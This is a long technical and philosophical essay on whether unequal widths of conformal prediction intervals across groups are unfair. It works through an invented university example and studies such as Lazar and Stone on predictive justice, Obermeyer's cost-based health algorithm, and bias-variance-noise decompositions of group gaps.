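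Pfohl and colleagues also consider groups in which the link between the records and the outcome differs, as it does between A and B. Here too, the best model can perform unequally across groups. If the university has only the earlier tests, and the model already makes the best use of them, nobody can reduce the residual spread in B below 7.7 points. The university could then equalize the widths only by making its predictions for A worse.

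Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome and gives the best possible probability for each group. Among people with the same predicted probability, it then performs equally well in every group, because a 30% chance involves the same uncertainty for everyone who has it. The less predictable group is worse off only in that more of its members have middling probabilities. But with a numerical outcome such as a test score, a student in B can point to a student in A who has the same predicted score and a much narrower range, so her complaint is more specific than any that a patient in the invented case could make.

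Pfohl and colleagues limit their claim to cases where accurate prediction for every group serves the policy's goal, and their basic result requires data that represent the population. They also insist that fairness depends on what happens to people when someone uses a model, not on the model alone. They advise working out how the groups' data differ, and comparing like with like, before drawing conclusions from a gap in performance.

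Their result is a serious problem for anyone who infers unfairness directly from unequal widths. It helps a developer with poor records less, because "best possible" means best given the recorded variables, and a model can make perfect use of those records even when they are poor for one group.

### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone (2023), in a conference handout for *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictions should be judged by more than their truth and accuracy. Their view falls between two others. Minimalists want engineers to attend to a model's performance and leave social harms to policy makers. Maximalists want to build just societies and have little patience for abstract criteria for algorithms. Lazar and Stone think engineers have their own responsibility, which they call predictive justice, distinct from the justice of the decisions people later make with the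 model.

Lazar and Stone argue that people who build instruments, datasets and models in unjust societies tend to treat the advantaged population as normal and optimize for it. As a result, the tools for measuring and understanding the world, "from sensors to the census", work better for people who are better off. Their poorer performance for everyone else then helps sustain the injustice. Lazar and Stone present this as an empirical claim. If it is true, they conclude, developers have reason to prioritize how well their models perform for disadvantaged groups, both to remedy an effect of past injustice and to avoid contributing to the practices that sustain injustice.

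From this they derive the principle that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. The principle does not require equal performance. Suppose B is a disadvantaged group, and giving B's records more weight in training would cut its margin from ± 12.7 to ± 11.0 while raising A's from ± 7.4 to ± 7.8. The original model fails the principle unless A's loss of 0.4 points is disproportionate to B's gain of 1.7. After the change, the model might pass even though B's intervals would still be much wider than A's. The handout doesn't specify what ratio of loss to gain counts as disproportionate, so this is left to judgement.

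Predictive injustice is worse when the underperformance is easier to avoid and when the reason for it is more objectionable. Lazar and Stone mention exam invigilation software that works less well on darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. The injustice is also worse when whoever endorses the model is more powerful. A state or a large technology company commits a more serious injustice than a small contractor endorsing the same model.

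Some gaps, however, are not unfair. The handout's example is inframarginality, where error rates differ because the groups' risks are distributed differently around a threshold. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with data on 18,000 American patients. They assume that diabetes screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. Under that rule, 1.7% of white patients with diabetes would go unscreened, compared with less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, because more white patients have risks below the threshold. Moving the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. But doctors would then screen white patients for whom screening does more harm than good, and fail to screen Asian patients who would benefit. Since Lazar and Stone treat this kind of gap as mitigating,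 the case is a reason not to require equal error rates, but it does little to weaken their principle.

Lazar and Stone's reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden shows how much their theory relies on background injustice. Hedden examined fairness criteria with a highly idealized case in which an algorithm performs differently for two groups without any apparent unfairness. Lazar and Stone agree that the case involves no predictive injustice, because a statistical artefact explains the whole difference, neither group is disadvantaged, and nothing is at stake for anyone. But they argue that the difference would begin to seem unfair if it recurred and carried benefits and burdens, and more so if one group already suffered systematic injustice. They think very abstract cases leave out the features that cause the injustice philosophers want to analyse. This reply means that their theory can't show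 that unequal performance is wrong in itself, regardless of the society in which it occurs.

The handout discusses performance in general and doesn't treat prediction intervals separately, but it is fairly clear how the principle would apply to them. The width of a correct interval is one measure of how well the model predicts, so wide intervals for a disadvantaged group are evidence of the kind of underperformance that Lazar and Stone have in mind. Stating the width honestly doesn't remove the underperformance, but it doesn't add a second wrong, whereas a false statement of confidence would. Replacing the pooled margin with separate ones would raise B's coverage from 82% to 90% and lower A's from 98% to 90%. A's loss is hardly disproportionate, since nobody was promised more than 90%. The theory therefore supports group-wise calibration, and the next question under the theory is whether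 the university could have made B's intervals narrower.

Intervals also help with a problem that Lazar and Stone raise about their own approach. An evaluator usually measures a model's errors at a decision threshold, and so has to assume a decision in advance, even though the prediction is supposed to justify the decision. Lazar and Stone call this a worrying circularity and suggest testing performance over a range of reasonable thresholds. An evaluator who compares coverage and width has to choose a stated probability, such as 90%, but does not need to know what anyone will do with the prediction.

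A more basic question is whether a prediction can wrong anyone. In the abstract of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone relate their theory to doxastic wrong, the idea that a belief about a person can wrong that person even if the believer never acts on it. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that the belief itself is not a wrong. It allows that people may wrong each other through the attitudes that lead to a belief, or through what they do because of it, and that they may owe each other more effort in gathering evidence. The paper is about beliefs in general and is not a reply to Lazar and Stone.

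If that is right, and if predictions are like beliefs in this respect, then a vague forecast does not itself wrong a student in B. She may still have a complaint about how little effort the university made to learn what predicts her score. Most of the reasons Lazar and Stone give are about how people build models, and these would still hold. But they would have to give up the suggestion that the prediction is a separate wrong from the neglect behind it.

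### When the advantaged group has the wider interval

The white group's wider intervals in the medical-expenditure study are a problem for anyone who objects to wider intervals as such, but not for Lazar and Stone, whose principle protects only systematically disadvantaged groups. They describe the principle as political rather than "welfarist", meaning that it concerns the structure of a society and not how well off each individual is. A white patient whose range is too wide to be useful may have reason to want a better model, but she has no claim under this principle.

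So even for Lazar and Stone, a wide interval is not unfair in itself. The same 25-point range would count against the model if B were a disadvantaged group, but not if B were advantaged. On their theory, an interval's fairness depends on the group's place in society, which nobody can determine from the residuals.

Those facts are sometimes hard to settle. In the Alzheimer's study, the model explained less of the variation among patients with less schooling, who plausibly count as disadvantaged. The cholesterol study gave wider intervals to the oldest volunteers, and people could reasonably disagree about whether older patients are systematically disadvantaged in medicine. Lazar and Stone leave open which groups are salient and how to treat people who belong to several.

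The medical-expenditure data also show that the principle is ambiguous. Taken literally, it can count a model as unjust even when the model already predicts better for the disadvantaged group. If the researchers could have narrowed non-white people's intervals further while making predictions only slightly worse for white people, the model was not predictively just. But when Lazar and Stone explain what makes an injustice more or less serious, they write about relative underperformance, and the model did not underperform for non-white people. Relative underperformance is closer to what most people mean by unfairness between groups, while the literal principle resembles a general duty to do as well as possible for people who are badly off.

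### When the developer could have done better

One case is difficult for the defence too, even without assuming any background injustice. Suppose the university doesn't bother to process B's records, so its model predicts the group average of 50 for every student in B. The model for A is unchanged. The residuals in B average zero because every prediction equals the group's mean, and their spread is the full standard deviation of B's scores, 10 points. The table compares this policy with two less negligent ones, one of which adds a second test that tracks later scores in B more closely.

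| What the university does for B | Explained share in B | 90% margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores B's records and predicts 50 for everyone | 0 | ± 16.4 | 90% |
| Uses the earlier tests | 0.4 | ± 12.7 | 90% |
| Adds a second, better test | 0.6 | ± 10.4 | 90% |

All three policies satisfy equalized coverage, and none involves systematic error against B as a group, so none is biased by Cleary's definition. Yet under the first policy the university does not distinguish between students in B, although it has the records to do so. It would be absurd to call that policy fair because the margin is correct.

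The defence goes wrong in claiming that width reflects "the evidence". That could mean the evidence the model uses, the evidence the university holds, or the evidence it could have obtained. Correct coverage concerns only the first, so the margin of ± 16.4 is accurate for this model even though the model discards information.

Part of the defence holds. If the university uses the crude model, it should print ± 16.4, because any narrower margin would be false. But the university may well discriminate against B by deciding to ignore B's records, even though the interval it prints is accurate and does not itself discriminate.

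Hutchinson and Mitchell describe a similar disagreement among testing experts in the 1970s. Cleary, who worked for a company that made tests, saw bias as a property of the test and was concerned with how to improve the test. Robert Thorndike, Robert Linn and Cole tended to take the test as given and asked how an institution could use it fairly. Those who defend wide intervals also take the model as given. That is reasonable for a hospital that has bought a finished product and can't alter it, but much less so for the company that chose the data.

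Romano and colleagues would probably accept all of this, since they think unequal widths should motivate further data collection. Lazar and Stone go further and consider it an injustice, if the group is disadvantaged, for a developer to see the unequal widths and not improve the model, whether or not anybody ever makes a harmful decision with it.

Their principle is too demanding, though. It weighs gains for the disadvantaged group only against losses in performance for the advantaged group, and leaves out money and time. More data about B would nearly always improve the predictions for B, and collecting it need not worsen the predictions for A. Read literally, then, the principle is so strict that almost every model built for a disadvantaged group fails it, including the one with the second test. Lazar and Stone can soften this by considering what is avoidable and how much power the organisation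 has. A small college that can't afford another test is less at fault than a national testing company that has never looked for one. But "avoidable" then has to mean avoidable at a reasonable cost. To apply that to B, an assessor would need to know how much of the 12.7-point margin better records could remove, and what those records would cost.

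## Can correct coverage hide errors about a group?

Conformal prediction widens an interval until it contains enough outcomes, whatever made the predictions miss. Some of the width of an interval with correct coverage may therefore come from a systematic error that the developer could correct, though people usually take a wide interval as a sign that the records contain little information about the group.

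### A systematic error that looks like uncertainty

Suppose the university has a third group of students, C. (This replaces the earlier group C, whose scores were more spread out.) These students score 6 points higher than predicted on average, and their residuals have a standard deviation of 5 points around that average. The university calibrates C separately, using absolute residuals, so it needs the margin m that contains 90% of C's scores when placed on both sides of the prediction. If the residuals are normally distributed, m solves

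Φ((m − 6)/5) − Φ((−m − 6)/5) = 0.9

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The answer is about 12.4, almost the same as B's margin of 12.7.

| | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 90% margin | ± 12.7 | ± 12.4 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Root of the average squared residual | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Average residual | 0 | +6 |
| Students who score above their interval | 5% | 10% |
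| Students who score below their interval | 5% | 0.01% |
| 90% range with each side set separately | −12.7 to +12.7 | −2.2 to +14.2 |

From the first three rows, most readers would conclude that B and C are equally hard to predict. The average squared residual, a common measure of accuracy, doesn't distinguish them either, because for C it adds the square of the systematic error (36) to the variance around it (25). The groups differ only in the direction of the misses. In B, the misses fall evenly above and below the range, while in C nearly every miss is a student who did better than the top of her range.

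The university can expose the error by calibrating the two sides of the interval separately, as in the medical-expenditure study. With 99 held-out students from C, it sorts the signed residuals and uses the fifth smallest and fifth largest as the lower and upper ends, which leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side. In a large sample, the ends settle at −2.2 and +14.2. A student in C with a prediction of 60 now gets a range from 57.8 to 74.2 instead of 47.6 to 72.4. Her prediction is close to the bottom of the new range, which strongly suggests that it is too low. The new range is also a third shorter, and not much longer than a range in A. Members of C are therefore nearly as predictable as members of A, although the symmetric interval made them look as hard to predict as members of B.

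This method needs more data because each side of the interval must have its own 5% miss rate. A finite 90% interval requires at least 19 held-out members instead of nine. A lopsided interval also does not by itself show that predictions run too low. That depends on the average residual, which can be zero even when a few very high outcomes stretch the interval's upper side.

*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) defines fair coverage separately for each side of the interval. The share of outcomes above a lower bound must be close to the stated level in every group, and applying the method twice gives two-sided intervals. The criterion multiplies each group's coverage gap by the group's share of the population before comparing the result with a tolerance, so it allows larger gaps in smaller groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, the gap can be up to 2 percentage points in a group that makes up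 half of the population, and up to 10 points in a group that makes up a tenth.

### Right for the group, wrong within it

Coverage of 90% in B is an average over B's students, so it can hide a subgroup with low coverage, just as pooled coverage can hide a group with low coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose intervals contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. If those patients were 4% of the total, 99% coverage for everyone else would keep the average at 95%.

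Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, found a milder case in Adult, a standard dataset of American incomes. They calibrated 90% intervals for salary separately for men and women, and coverage was 90.0% for both. But in the lowest-paid tenth, the intervals contained the true salary of about 65% of men and 55% of women. Among the highest-paid, the intervals missed men more often. Calibrating separately barely reduced these differences. Over 20 salary bins, the coverage gap between the sexes averaged 4.97 percentage points with separate calibration and 5.01 without it.

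Wang and colleagues propose a different standard, *Equal Opportunity of Coverage*. Let V be 1 if a person's interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, let A be the person's group and let Y be the outcome. The standard requires that

P(V = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(V = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and every outcome y

and that overall coverage reach the stated level. Coverage may differ between low and high salaries, but a man and a woman with the same salary must have the same chance that their intervals contain it.

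A model can fail this standard without making systematic errors, as groups A and B show. Predictions for both groups are centred and their intervals are correct. Yet among students who go on to score 30, the interval contains the score for 80% of those in A and only 56% of those in B. Among students who score 50, the figures are 93% in A and 99% in B. Coverage differs because predictions in B stay closer to the average. For students who end up with score y, the average residual is (1 − γ)(y − 50), which for a score of 30 is −4 in A and −12 in B. A model with weak information about a group will always predict scores that are too high, on average, for the members who turn out to do badly, because that information can't identify them in advance.

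The result for low-paid women could come from unequal uncertainty, systematic error or both, so it doesn't by itself show that the model was systematically wrong about women. It still matters to the people concerned. If the university wants to find students who are likely to fail, its intervals for B are most misleading for those students, and nearly always in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that equalized coverage and their own standard cannot both hold if the outcome is related to the group and coverage varies with the outcome. The theorem is true for outcomes with two values but can fail for outcomes with more. Suppose that salaries are low, middle or high for 30%, 40% and 30% of men and for 40%, 20% and 40% of women, and that coverage at the three levels is 80%, 90% and 100% for both sexes. Overall coverage is then 90% for both sexes, so both standards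 hold. Such coincidences are unlikely in real data, so a developer who enforces one standard will probably not meet the other exactly.

The researchers' method divides the range of outcomes into bins and computes a margin for each combination of group and bin, with the same target coverage for every group in a bin. Because a new person's bin is unknown, the method finds the values in each bin that would fall inside the interval if the person belonged there, then joins the pieces. It then shifts the target coverage between bins to make the intervals as short as possible on average. In the Adult data, this reduced the average gap between the sexes from 4.97 points to 3.05, with intervals about 2% shorter. Coverage moved to 91.0% for men and 89.6% for women. A cruder method that aimed for 90% coverage in every salary bin produced intervals 70% wider than those from separate calibration by sex.

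### Why no method can promise coverage to every individual

Ideally, each person's interval would have the stated coverage given everything on record about that person. Guaranteeing this without assumptions about the data requires intervals of infinite average length if the outcome has no upper or lower limit.

A short proof by Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, also deals with outcomes on a limited scale, such as scores from 0 to 100. It considers one exact combination of characteristics, x, so specific that no held-out student has it. It then compares the real world with a second world that is identical except that students with characteristics x are equally likely to get any score. Nobody could tell from the held-out records which world they came from, so the method has to behave the same way in both. To contain such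 a student's score 90% of the time in the second world, the range must cover at least 90% of the scale on average. The range for x must therefore average at least 90 points in the real world too, however predictable the student's score really is. The university could get 90% coverage with an average range of 90 points without any data, by giving nine students in ten, chosen at random, a range of 0 to 100 and the tenth an empty range.

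Making assumptions about the data can avoid the theorem's conclusion. As an example of what a strong model makes possible, Tibshirani and colleagues give the textbook interval from linear regression. It has correct coverage at every combination of characteristics if outcomes follow a straight line with normally distributed errors of constant spread. But if these assumptions are false for some kinds of people, the coverage is wrong for them, and a reader can't tell this from the interval.

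Barber and colleagues looked for a compromise in which coverage has to be correct in every subgroup above a certain size. One crude method is for the university to print 99% intervals for all of B, which ensures 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of B. Only 1% of students then fall outside their intervals, and even if all of them belonged to one tenth of the group, that tenth would still have 90% coverage. However, the margin grows from ± 12.7 to about ± 20. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without making assumptions. The difficulty is that "every subgroup" includes countless arbitrary collections of people whom nobody would think of as a group. They suggest that a patient wants to know that the intervals work for people similar to her.

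### What methods for overlapping groups achieve

The practical alternative is to list in advance the groups that matter and guarantee coverage in each. Group-wise calibration does this only for groups that don't overlap, but a student can belong to group B, be a woman and be the first in her family to attend university. Ten such yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and many have too few held-out cases to give a finite interval.

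One solution is to calibrate within each original group and give a person who belongs to several groups the widest of their intervals. Every group then gets at least the stated coverage, but *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that the coverage is systematically too high. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) compares a version of this approach for prediction sets with one that calibrates the final combined set directly. Direct calibration can give smaller sets, but neither approach is always better.

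Another solution builds the margin from parts:

margin = b₀ + b₁ × (in B) + b₂ × (woman) + b₃ × (first in family)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the student and 0 otherwise. The analyst chooses the b's to minimize a penalty on the held-out students. Each point by which a student's absolute residual exceeds her margin adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.1. Raising b₁ slightly therefore lowers the penalty by 0.9 per point for every student in B whose score is outside her interval and raises it by 0.1 per point for every student in B whose score is inside. At the minimum these effects balance, so nine students in B are inside for each one outside, which is 90% coverage. The same argument applies to women and to first-generation students, so one set of b's gives correct coverage in all the overlapping groups at once.

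This balance holds for the held-out students but only approximately for new ones, and coverage can fall well short when there are many groups. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, close the gap by including the new student in the calculation, with each possible score in turn. For a list of k groups, n held-out cases and a group that makes up a share p of the population, they prove that

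1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + k/((n + 1)p)

With 20 groups and 9,999 held-out cases, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 92%. With 999 held-out cases, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out needlessly wide intervals. A randomized version of the method achieves exactly 90% coverage in every listed group, but it may give two students with identical records different intervals.

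Guarantees of this kind apply only to the characteristics the analyst has listed. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in American communities and required correct coverage when weighting communities by their share of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Their method achieved this, while pooled calibration gave correct coverage only overall. They did not require the same for age and income, and their diagnostics showed coverage that was too low in communities with older residents and too high in those with high median incomes. The diagnostics were accurate, so an analyst could at least use them to identify the neglected characteristic and add it.

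*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the approach to groups that depend partly on the outcome, such as low-paid women, and to groups whose membership the analyst can only estimate. The method could therefore address the kind of gap that Wang and colleagues found. Its coverage is approximate, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per group. In a test on toxic online comments with 16 overlapping groups, it came closest to the target coverage once it had more than about 500 held-out comments per group. With 250, a simpler method that considered only whether a comment was toxic did better.

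The methods are still weakest for small groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a limit on the coverage shortfall for a single held-out sample that is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. The limit for a group that makes up 2% of the population is therefore five times as large as for one that makes up 10%. The methods work well with enough data. In a test with 20 overlapping groups, *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that two of the methods had near-perfect coverage in every group.

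### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these methods measure coverage against recorded outcomes. If the records are distorted for one group, intervals can have correct coverage of the recorded outcomes and still contain the true ones too rarely. Suppose examiners mark students in B five points too low, and the university trains its model on those marks. The average residual is zero, the misses are evenly balanced, and the ± 12.7 margin contains the recorded mark for 90% of students but the mark they deserved for only 83%. In A, where the margin is narrower, the same unfair marking would reduce coverage of the deserved marks to 70%.

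Records of crime and illness can have the same fault. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites research showing that police make more of their arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans, and that medical records leave out illnesses that doctors never diagnosed. A model that predicts arrests accurately can therefore still be wrong about offences.

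Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial system that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The system predicted each patient's future cost and used it to measure need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

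The cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. The distortion came from differences in health spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment and so cost more than equally sick patients from minorities. Obermeyer and colleagues studied scores, not intervals, but the same problem applies to intervals. A 90% interval for cost could have had the same width and exactly 90% coverage in both groups, and a hospital that read it as an interval for need would still have underestimated Black patients' need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that the model would have passed a conventional validation check.

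The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers stated this limit themselves. The size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere, but whatever its size, no analysis of predicted and recorded costs alone can show that cost is a poor measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a second measure, the patients' actual health, to show that.

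### Checks that separate the faults

Correct coverage is weak evidence unless the width of the intervals is also checked. Deng and colleagues observe that an interval spanning the entire number line satisfies equalized coverage for any groups. Checking average width as well is still not quite enough. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues describe how to "cheat" by returning every possible label in 90% of cases and none in the rest, which gives 90% coverage without using any information. They therefore require correct coverage among cases that received the same threshold for inclusion. The cheat fails this test because its coverage is 100% in some cases and 0% in the others.

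Group C would pass that test because everyone in C has the same margin and 90% coverage. To find the error, an auditor has to examine the residuals themselves. A suspicious result on any of the following checks could have an innocent explanation, which the auditor has to rule out.

| Check within each group | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual, at each level of prediction | It differs from zero | Chance, if the group is small |
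| Misses by side | Most outcomes outside the interval are on one side | Skewed outcomes, with an average residual of zero |
| Coverage by outcome level | People with the same outcome have lower coverage in one group | Weaker information about that group, as in B |
| Coverage by smaller subgroup | It is below the stated level | Chance, especially after many comparisons |
| Comparison with a second measure of the outcome | People with equal predictions differ on it | Distortion in the second measure |

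An auditor should calculate the average residual at each level of prediction, because that average is zero for a sound model. At a given level of outcome, the average is not zero even for a sound model, as in the example of the students who scored 30. An average over the whole group isn't sufficient, because errors at different levels can cancel out.

The checks on residuals need little data. With 100 held-out students from C, the average residual has a standard error of half a point, so an error of 6 points is easy to detect. About ten of those students fall outside the symmetric interval, and if misses were equally likely on each side, all ten would land above it only about once in a thousand times. Subgroup coverage is much harder to measure. In a subgroup of 50 people with true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 4 percentage points, and an auditor who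 tests 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level should expect around five false alarms. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers an open-source package, covmetrics, with measures of uneven coverage designed to give fewer misleading results.

Comparison with a second measure depends more on judgement than on statistics. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for hospital models, presents this as a design-stage question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs.

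The university can easily fix its predictions for group C by adding 6 points to each one and resetting the margin to ± 8.2. The average residual is then zero, the misses are balanced, and the remaining width reflects the model's real uncertainty about C's students.

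## Where does the extra uncertainty come from, and does the source matter?

Even without systematic error, two groups' intervals can be equally wide for different reasons. The university may have seen too few students from B or asked them the wrong questions, or events after the prediction may disrupt their results more often. Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Reducible* (or epistemic) uncertainty is the part that more training data or a better model would remove. *Irreducible* (or aleatoric) uncertainty is the part that would remain even with the best possible model, given the recorded variables. Developers who call a group's uncertainty irreducible often mean that nobody is to blame for it, but whether that follows depends on why those variables were recorded and others weren't.

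### What makes a group harder to predict

One cause is a shortage of training cases. The fewer people a model is trained on, the more its estimated coefficients depend on who happened to be in the sample. In a linear model with k coefficients, n training cases and normally distributed predictors, this sampling error adds roughly k/(n − k − 1) times the irreducible variance to the average squared residual. Suppose the irreducible variance in B is 45 and the university estimates 20 coefficients from 120 of B's students. Sampling error then adds about 9. With 1,200 students, it would add less than 1.

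Making the groups equal in size is not a substitute for collecting more cases. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) trained a model to classify photographs of skin lesions. They first used 8,260 images of people aged 60 and over and 10,892 of younger people, then 7,251 of each. The model trained on equal numbers had a smaller accuracy gap between the age groups but was less accurate for both. When the researchers kept only that model's more confident predictions, the gap grew.

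Another cause is the choice of variables. Suppose the university tries out 100 questions on a sample in which nine in ten students belong to A, and keeps the 20 that best predict later scores overall. Most of those 20 will predict well in A. A question that predicts well only in B hardly improves overall accuracy, so the university drops it. Recruiting more students from B later can't make up for this, because the university no longer asks that question.

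The records may also measure the right thing badly. Transcripts from B's schools may have gaps, or examiners there may mark less consistently.

A model can also be too simple for a group. It might add the same amount to every student's predicted score for each extra hour of study, when in B an extra hour helps students without a job much more. The predictions are then too low for some of B's students and too high for others. These errors can cancel out at every predicted score, so they don't show up in the checks on average residuals, but they still widen the interval.

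Finally, the outcomes themselves may vary more, as they did for the students whose scores had a standard deviation of 14. Illness, a move or a parent's lost job can change a student's results after the prediction is made, and such events may be more common in group B.

Under the usual definition, uncertainty is reducible only if it comes from the shortage of cases or the overly simple model. Uncertainty from badly chosen variables, noisy records and the accidents of life counts as irreducible, even though the university could choose better questions and keep better records.

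### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, introduced a method for tracing a gap between groups to its sources. They adapted an existing decomposition of prediction error. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For squared errors, three quantities then describe its performance in a group:

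- *Noise* is the average squared difference between the outcome and the best possible prediction from the recorded variables.
- *Bias* is the average squared difference between that best prediction and the model's own prediction averaged over all the samples.
- *Variance* is the average squared difference between the prediction from a single sample and that average.

They add up exactly:

average squared residual in a group = noise + bias + variance

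so the gap between two groups is

gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

"Bias" has another meaning here. It is how far the model typically is from the best prediction for each person, and it can be large even when the group's residuals average zero.

The average squared residual is 20 in A and 60 in B. The table shows one possible breakdown of these totals, with the remedy that Chen and colleagues associate with each part.

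| Part | Group A | Group B | Remedy | B's margin if the part fell to A's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 18 | 45 | Record additional variables | ± 9.4 |
| Bias | 1 | 6 | Use a more flexible model | ± 12.2 |
| Variance | 1 | 9 | Collect more training cases | ± 11.9 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | All three | ± 7.4 |

With these figures, a better model and more training cases would close about a third of the gap between the groups. The rest is noise, and Chen and colleagues prove that only more information or a worse model could offset it, in line with Pfohl and colleagues' result. For yes-or-no predictions, the components of the error must be weighted before they are added, because variance can occasionally reduce error. When the typical prediction is wrong, an unusual training sample may produce the right one.

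To separate variance from the other parts of the error, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size and plot its error in each group. They assume the error follows the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training cases. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

The researchers tested this on the Adult dataset, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference between these miss rates by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-paid men and 3.3% of the lower-paid women. This difference of about 8 points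 would hardly change with more data.

The source of the gap also varied from task to task. When a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, its average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The researchers' analysis suggests that more reviews from the less represented gender might eliminate the difference. In a study of 25,879 intensive-care patients, predictions of death in hospital were not most accurate for white patients, the largest ethnic group, so the number of cases can't be the whole explanation. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues suggest using clusters of patients like this one to decide which further variables to record.

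### Irreducible given which records?

*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* uses the same decomposition and calls noise "an inevitable part of the loss". That is true for someone who can only change the model. But Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unobserved variables, so measuring some of those variables can reduce the lowest achievable error.

Group B's explained share of 0.4 may therefore describe the university's questionnaire and say little about the students. Suppose preparation accounts for 80% of the variation in later scores in both groups. The questionnaire measures preparation almost perfectly in A. In B, where students understand some of the questions differently, only half of the variation in answers reflects real differences in preparation. Psychologists call this fraction the *reliability* of a measure. If the errors in the answers are random,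 then

explained share = share explained by true preparation × reliability

which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in B. Students in B are just as predictable as students in A, but the university has a worse instrument for them. If it gave B's students the questionnaire twice and averaged the answers, reliability would rise to 0.67 and the margin would fall from ± 12.7 to ± 11.2. With four independent rounds it would fall to ± 9.9. All of the uncertainty that disappears was irreducible by definition as long as the university had only one set of answers.

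The same records also fit a less hopeful explanation. The questionnaire might work perfectly in B, and preparation might really account for only 40% of the variation there. The correlations, residuals and intervals would be identical under both explanations, so no analysis of the existing data could tell them apart. The university could find out which is right by asking 50 students in B to answer the questionnaire again a week later. The two sets of answers should have a correlation of about 0.5 if the questionnaire is at fault, and close to 1 if it works well.

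Irreducible uncertainty is hard to measure, even for a fixed set of variables. In the income data, Chen and colleagues estimated the lowest error rate that any model could achieve for men. One method gave a range of 0.1% to 4%, and another gave 10% to 19%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. Under both methods, the estimated noise is greater for men than for women. But a developer who says that a particular share of a group's uncertainty is irreducible is relying on an estimate that may be several times too high or too low.

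### The same job seekers, modelled 900 ways

Uncertainty depends on who builds the model as well as on the people and their records. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) tested how much the model builder matters in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*. They used German administrative records to predict whether newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. Employment offices in several countries have tried using such predictions to decide who gets help.

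The researchers listed six decisions that developers might reasonably make differently: the size of the training sample, the years it covers, whether to leave out characteristics such as age or nationality, whether to leave out non-German people, whether to put the variables on a common scale, and which of five types of model to use. Combining all the options gave 900 pipelines. The researchers trained each one on up to 25,000 cases from 2014 or earlier, calibrated it on 86,692 cases from 2015 and tested it on 89,710 from 2016. Calibration was pooled, with a target of 90%.

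The prediction sets contained either one label or both. Their average size ranged from 1.11 to 1.33 depending on the pipeline, so between 11% and 33% of job seekers got both labels, which left open whether they would be unemployed for more than a year. The type of model accounted for 31% of the variation in average set size, scaling for 19%, the size of the training sample for 18%, and the combination of model and scaling for a further 17%. When the researchers predicted three levels of risk instead of two, the size of the training sample accounted for the most variation, at 36%, and the type of model for 20%.

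The effect of scaling is the hardest to explain if width is a fact about people. Putting variables on a common scale adds no information about any job seeker, yet leaving them unscaled increased the average set size by 0.047, almost as much as the 0.051 increase from training on 1,000 cases instead of 25,000.

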